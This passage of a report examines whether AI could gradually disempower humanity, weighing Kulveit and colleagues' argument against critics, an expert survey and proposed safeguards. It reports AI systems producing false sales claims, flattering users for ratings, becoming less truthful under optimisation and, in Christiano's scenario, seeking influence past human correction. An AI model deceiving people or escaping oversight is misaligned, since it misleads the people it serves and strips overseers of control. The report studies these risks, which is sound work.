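A common objection is that people select the traits of AI systems, as they do when they breed domestic animals. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs for obedience and got rid of those that bit. In an experiment that began in the Soviet Union in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes in each generation, and within a few decades most of the foxes sought out human company. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this case against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, arguing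 that even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish systems as long as intelligent buyers and developers choose the traits they want.

However, breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the ones they would want on reflection. People who liked flat faces bred pugs that struggle to breathe. Users of Claude.ai tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a developer who selected for user ratings could end up with a more flattering adviser without wanting one. Breeders also select for what serves the owner, which can harm other people, such as those a guard dog bites.

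The comparison with domestic animals weakens further once AI systems do the choosing. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over the next generation of systems if the current generation develops it, and he thinks such generations could follow one another very quickly. Boudry and Friederich accept a version of this point, agreeing that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision, as feral animals do.

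El and Zou's experiment falls between the two cases. GPT-4o-mini picked the winning pitches, so one AI system selected what another would learn. But people had chosen GPT-4o-mini, written its instructions and set sales as the goal. They could also have added a penalty for false claims, but only if they knew the pitches contained them, which the sales figures did not show. The researchers found the false claims only by running a separate check, which a firm interested in sales might never have paid for.

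## Could these steps add up to a loss of control that cannot be reversed?

People could undo most of the losses of control described so far, at some expense. Australia cancelled its false debts, Klarna recruited staff again, and a hospital that still employs enough radiologists can return to double reading. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that replacing people with AI in many roles could still add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power. The best available way to test this hypothesis is to examine each step of the argument separately, because if people waited to see whether it came true, they could not reverse the loss.

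### From Wiener to Christiano

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its own programmer. He wrote that people could in principle correct such a machine, but if it acted much faster than they did, their correction might come too late. They therefore had to be sure beforehand that its purpose was one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

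Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer becomes indispensable once an institution has built so much around it that removing it would wreck the institution, even if the institution had managed well before. He also described large programs that many programmers had patched over the years until nobody understood them. He thought some decisions, such as a judge's, should stay with people even if a computer could make them well.

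In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier to measure than safety. Robodebt's managers made a similar mistake without machine learning when they judged their scheme by the number of reviews and the money saved. Christiano expected people to keep correcting such measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for people to steer. In the second half of his scenario, training also produces systems that seek influence because it helps them score well. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover.

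### Six claims about society

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to the same result that does not require AI systems to seek influence. In their account, every system could do what its owner asked and people could still lose control of society as a whole. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
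3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough from what people want, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not be able to recover.

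The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. A woman can buy coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. If nobody needs her work and no government replaces her income, farmers and shippers have less reason to supply what she wants.

States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, but a government that controls automated forces has less reason to worry about that. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' cooperation. They make a similar argument about culture. Even the most destructive ideologies have needed living followers, and communities that harmed themselves badly enough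 tended to disappear. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to one another would not have that limit.

The fifth claim is partly a reply to the obvious remedy of taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden from the economy to politics, where people's influence is also under pressure. Giving the state more power over the media to protect people from harmful machine-made culture would have the same drawback.

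Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than today, but most economic activity serves ends they did not choose. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages might not mean that people are safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task.

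### An accumulation of smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, proposed another slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Among this report's sources, the fullest account of it is by a critic, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance that erodes trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society alone, but each leaves it less able to cope with the next, until some event causes a collapse it cannot reverse. For example, an epidemic would do more damage in a country where cyberattacks had disabled hospitals and people no longer believed official warnings.

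Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it could keep running smoothly for purposes that people no longer set. A government might prevent a breakdown with backup systems and better security and still be moving toward the second scenario.

Developers' safety tests are a poor way to detect gradual loss of control. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks. Leading developers typically test their models for abilities related to sudden loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. These tests leave out gradual loss because a company can check before release whether a model can break into a computer, but not what will happen to hiring after 10,000 employers have adopted it.

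### Observed, plausible or assumed

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Institutions broadly serve people, without a guarantee | Observed, with terrible exceptions |
| They do so partly because they need people's work | Plausible, with mixed historical evidence |
| Replacing people weakens their influence | Observed in some organisations, plausible for whole societies |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Observed on a small scale, in experiments |
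| Weakness spreads from one system to another | Observed among human institutions, plausible for AI |
| The result is permanent disempowerment | Assumed |

History supports the second claim only in part. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers. But serfs and enslaved people did indispensable work and had almost no say in how they were governed, so being needed does not guarantee political influence. Pensioners have considerable influence in many democracies even though they no longer work. They may keep it only because other people still work, and no country has yet tried doing without workers.

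Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less, and researchers disagree about the results. Comparisons between countries have often linked oil wealth to authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general link. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive such a change, although Norway still needs most of its citizens to work.

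The evidence for the third claim comes from individual organisations, such as the Australian aged-care service, whose assessors cannot correct the tool's results. AI has barely begun to replace people across the economy, and few US firms report job cuts related to it.

Support for the fourth claim is also thin. Models trained to win over simulated customers and voters became slightly less truthful in most cases, but one became more truthful.

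Power in one part of society can spread to others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already lobby against some regulation. Preferences in the software could also shift influence, since a screening model that marks down applicants who are sceptical of AI affects who later decides how much to delegate to AI.

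The claims in the table are hard to combine into a single probability. If the last five each had a 70% chance of being true and were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.7⁵, or 17%. But the fifth claim is that failures help to cause one another, which would raise the figure. Early failures might also alarm people into acting, which would lower it. Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story, has put the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction at 50%, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. There is no record of similar events to check such a number against.

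### What would make a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of such a path is not evidence for the whole. They count the last step, permanent disempowerment, as reached only when people have lost every realistic way back for good. Extensive delegation, or even deep dependence, does not meet that standard if people still have, for example, the right to decide, another system to switch to, or institutions able to change the arrangement. People could be healthy and prosperous when the loss becomes permanent.

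Four conditions could close off the way back.

The first is lost skill. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 specialists who can read scans without AI, stops training new ones, and loses 5% of them each year. After 20 years it has 358 left. If it then resumes training and each specialist can train one newcomer in five years, the number doubles every five years (ignoring retirements) and returns to 1,000 in about seven years. If the country waits 40 years, it has 129 left and needs about 15 years to recover. Recovery takes longer as more skill is lost, but the loss becomes permanent only if the last teachers leave and nobody can relearn the skill from books and old cases, which is unlikely in most professions.

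Losing a skill is much more dangerous when there is no working alternative while new people are trained. A country can wait seven years for more radiologists if it can send scans abroad, but it cannot wait seven years for electricity or benefit payments. Michigan had no working alternative to MiDAS. An agency with several suppliers to choose from can replace one system with another, though this helps less if all the suppliers build on the same model.

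The institutions that correct mistakes could also come to depend on AI. Courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually stopped Robodebt and the Dutch risk model, largely without help from the software they were investigating. A future regulator might need one AI system to understand another, and a court might use a model to summarise the evidence against the company that built it. Such tools could improve oversight, and anyone examining millions of automated decisions will probably need them. But if the regulator's model misses the same errors as the agency's, neither institution will notice them. This is probably the most important of the four conditions, because working courts and regulators can order a remedy for the other three.

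Finally, Wiener's problem of speed matters most when a decision is irreversible. An exchange can cancel faulty trades made in half a second, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Speed also matters over longer periods. If a company replaces its systems every three months and a court case takes four years, the judge will rule on a system that the company stopped using long ago.

None of these conditions alone would make a loss of control permanent for a whole society, and no society has met all four. Some workplaces have met one or two in a mild form. The conditions may reinforce one another, since an institution that has lost its skilled staff has fewer people who could build an alternative or explain to a court what went wrong.

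### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička mainly objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition. He points out that English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, that farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later, and that Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organise better than the textile workers did. He also doubts that a single path would lead to "global and permanent" disempowerment, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different laws and institutions.

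He expects the future to differ between countries. One country might restrict AI after mass protests, while in another, people whose jobs depend on the AI industry might defend it. Fear of future AI could also suddenly change policy before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and redistribution as corrective forces, though they argue that these may only move the problem elsewhere. But they say little about strikes, elections and protest movements, except that AI-powered policing could suppress them. Jedlička's examples are also less reassuring than they first appear, because the machine-breakers lost and the machines stayed in use. He accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen those in power, and that people could still lose control permanently.

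A small model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that each year organisations hand over to AI 10% of the decisions that people still make, and also take some delegated decisions back. If x is the share of decisions delegated and b is the yearly rate of taking them back:

next x = x + 0.10 × (1 − x) − b × x

The result depends on what happens to b as delegation spreads (all the figures are invented):

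| Yearly rate of taking decisions back | Where the delegated share settles |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 67% |
| Starts at 5% and falls as people's share shrinks: b = 0.05 × (1 − x) | 100% |
| Starts at zero and rises as delegation spreads: b = 0.30 × x | 43% |

Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect the second row, because the people who would take decisions back are losing their jobs, skills and influence. Jedlička considers something like the third row at least as likely, because more people resist as they lose more. The reversals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands show that the rate at which people take decisions back is not zero today, but not whether it would rise or fall if AI were making most decisions. A delegated share of 67% would not by itself mean that people had lost control, because the model counts every decision equally, regardless of its importance.

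A developer can evidently stop work on a new model when it chooses to, at least while no customer depends on it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press and Reuters reported. Withdrawing a system that hospitals or benefit offices use every day is much harder, and the decision would involve many organisations with different interests. OpenAI was also responding to specific safety problems, whereas gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident that gives anyone a clear reason to stop.

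### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from its use in products and its adoption by organisations. Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits, workplaces and laws. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, since owners had to rebuild them around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades too, and that a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

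They also argue that firms have a commercial reason to keep control, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. People could keep control without checking every output, by restricting what a system can access, monitoring it for unusual behaviour and designing it to fail safely, much as stock exchanges set limits for trading programs.

Slow adoption would help a great deal, since courts and parliaments need years to respond. But it does not refute the hypothesis, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a sudden jump in either technology or adoption. The commercial argument is strongest when a firm suffers from its own mistakes, which it seldom does when its software rejects good applicants. Supervising AI keeps people in control only if they can do it effectively, and human review became thinner as output grew at the software company that He and colleagues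 studied.

### Control over what people care about

Another reply is that people may not need control over AI systems at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People ultimately care about having food, shelter, friends and good services, and they might keep control of those things without directly controlling the AI systems involved. Most people already rely on power stations they could not operate.

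This definition has four requirements. A person or group must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. Their means must be strong and varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system they use must pursue compatible goals. Control also comes in levels, so a manager who no longer approves each purchase may still decide the company's purpose.

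The definition is useful because it separates delegation from loss of control, but it makes some losses easier to see than others. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains any, and that systems far weaker than a superintelligence can cause this. Such a loss has also long been possible without AI.

The ability to change goals is especially important for gradual disempowerment. If AI systems feed, house and entertain a population very well, its members get what they want today. But if they later want something else and nobody can redirect the systems, they have lost control by this definition, however comfortable they are. People could be in roughly this position in the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. So the reply counters the idea that all delegation is dangerous, but not the claim that people might lose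 the power to change course.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

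One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covered people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, to the point where people might feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their lives. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

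The experts rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five most severe risks if companies and governments continued as usual. Loss of agency was not among these five, whose average scores differed only slightly, from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

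The experts estimated an average 18.0% chance of catastrophe from a related risk, the concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns the AI. The 95% confidence interval, from 12.1% to 24.8%, describes uncertainty about that average, not the range of individual opinions, which was much wider. Overreliance on AI, another related risk, ranked only 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to the extreme outcomes.

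The study is a weak test of gradual disempowerment for several reasons. Five years is a short time for a process that could take decades. The severity scale had columns for deaths, money, rights and democracy, but none for people's influence over their own lives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that slow social changes may be harder to picture on such a scale than security disasters. A loss of $100 billion also counts as catastrophic, although an economy can recover from it, so the probabilities are very weak evidence about whether the harm would be permanent. People who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

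### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, making democratic processes faster, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They have not tested any of these, and they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because each limit sacrifices some benefit and so gives companies a reason to evade it. Countries that accept such limits could also fall behind those that don't.

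More modest measures could at least keep delegation reversible. One is to track how many decisions people still change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Hospitals can record how often doctors overrule the software, as the Swedish screening trial did. If reviewers overrule the software less often over time, an organisation would also need to plant errors to tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers have become less attentive. There is little evidence yet that publishing such figures changes how organisations behave.

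Another measure is to keep enough people in practice to do the work by hand. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the controls despite years of automated flying, but they had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that manual practice should include the thinking as well as the routine task. An organisation can also bring a skill back before it disappears. The US Naval Academy had dropped navigation by the stars years earlier but resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an attack could disable GPS. A navy can justify the cost of such training more easily than a firm whose competitors have stopped paying for it.

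Manual capacity is of little use if nobody knows how to switch to it, so organisations could rehearse withdrawing their software. Ireland's public health service had to withdraw its software without warning in May 2021, when criminals encrypted its computers. Staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. An independent review criticised its lack of preparation. This is good evidence that an unplanned withdrawal is painful, but weaker evidence that a rehearsal would have made it much easier. A planned test can be small, like Agarwal and Sen's removal of AI Overviews from a few hundred people's search results. An agency could process a random 2% of its claims without AI for a month and measure the delays, while it still has the staff to do so.

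The last measure is to protect the right of appeal, including the time, information and help that people need to use it. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that in 2022 patients or their doctors appealed about 10% of treatment refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private plans mostly for older Americans. The insurers fully or partly reversed 83% of the refusals that were appealed. Many of these refusals may have had nothing to do with AI, but they illustrate how many errors could go uncorrected when few people appeal. Of every 100 refusals, people successfully challenged about 8. If the 90 that nobody appealed were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, about 37 wrong refusals stood. An agency could catch more errors by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions, and by correcting all similar cases when an appeal reveals a general error.
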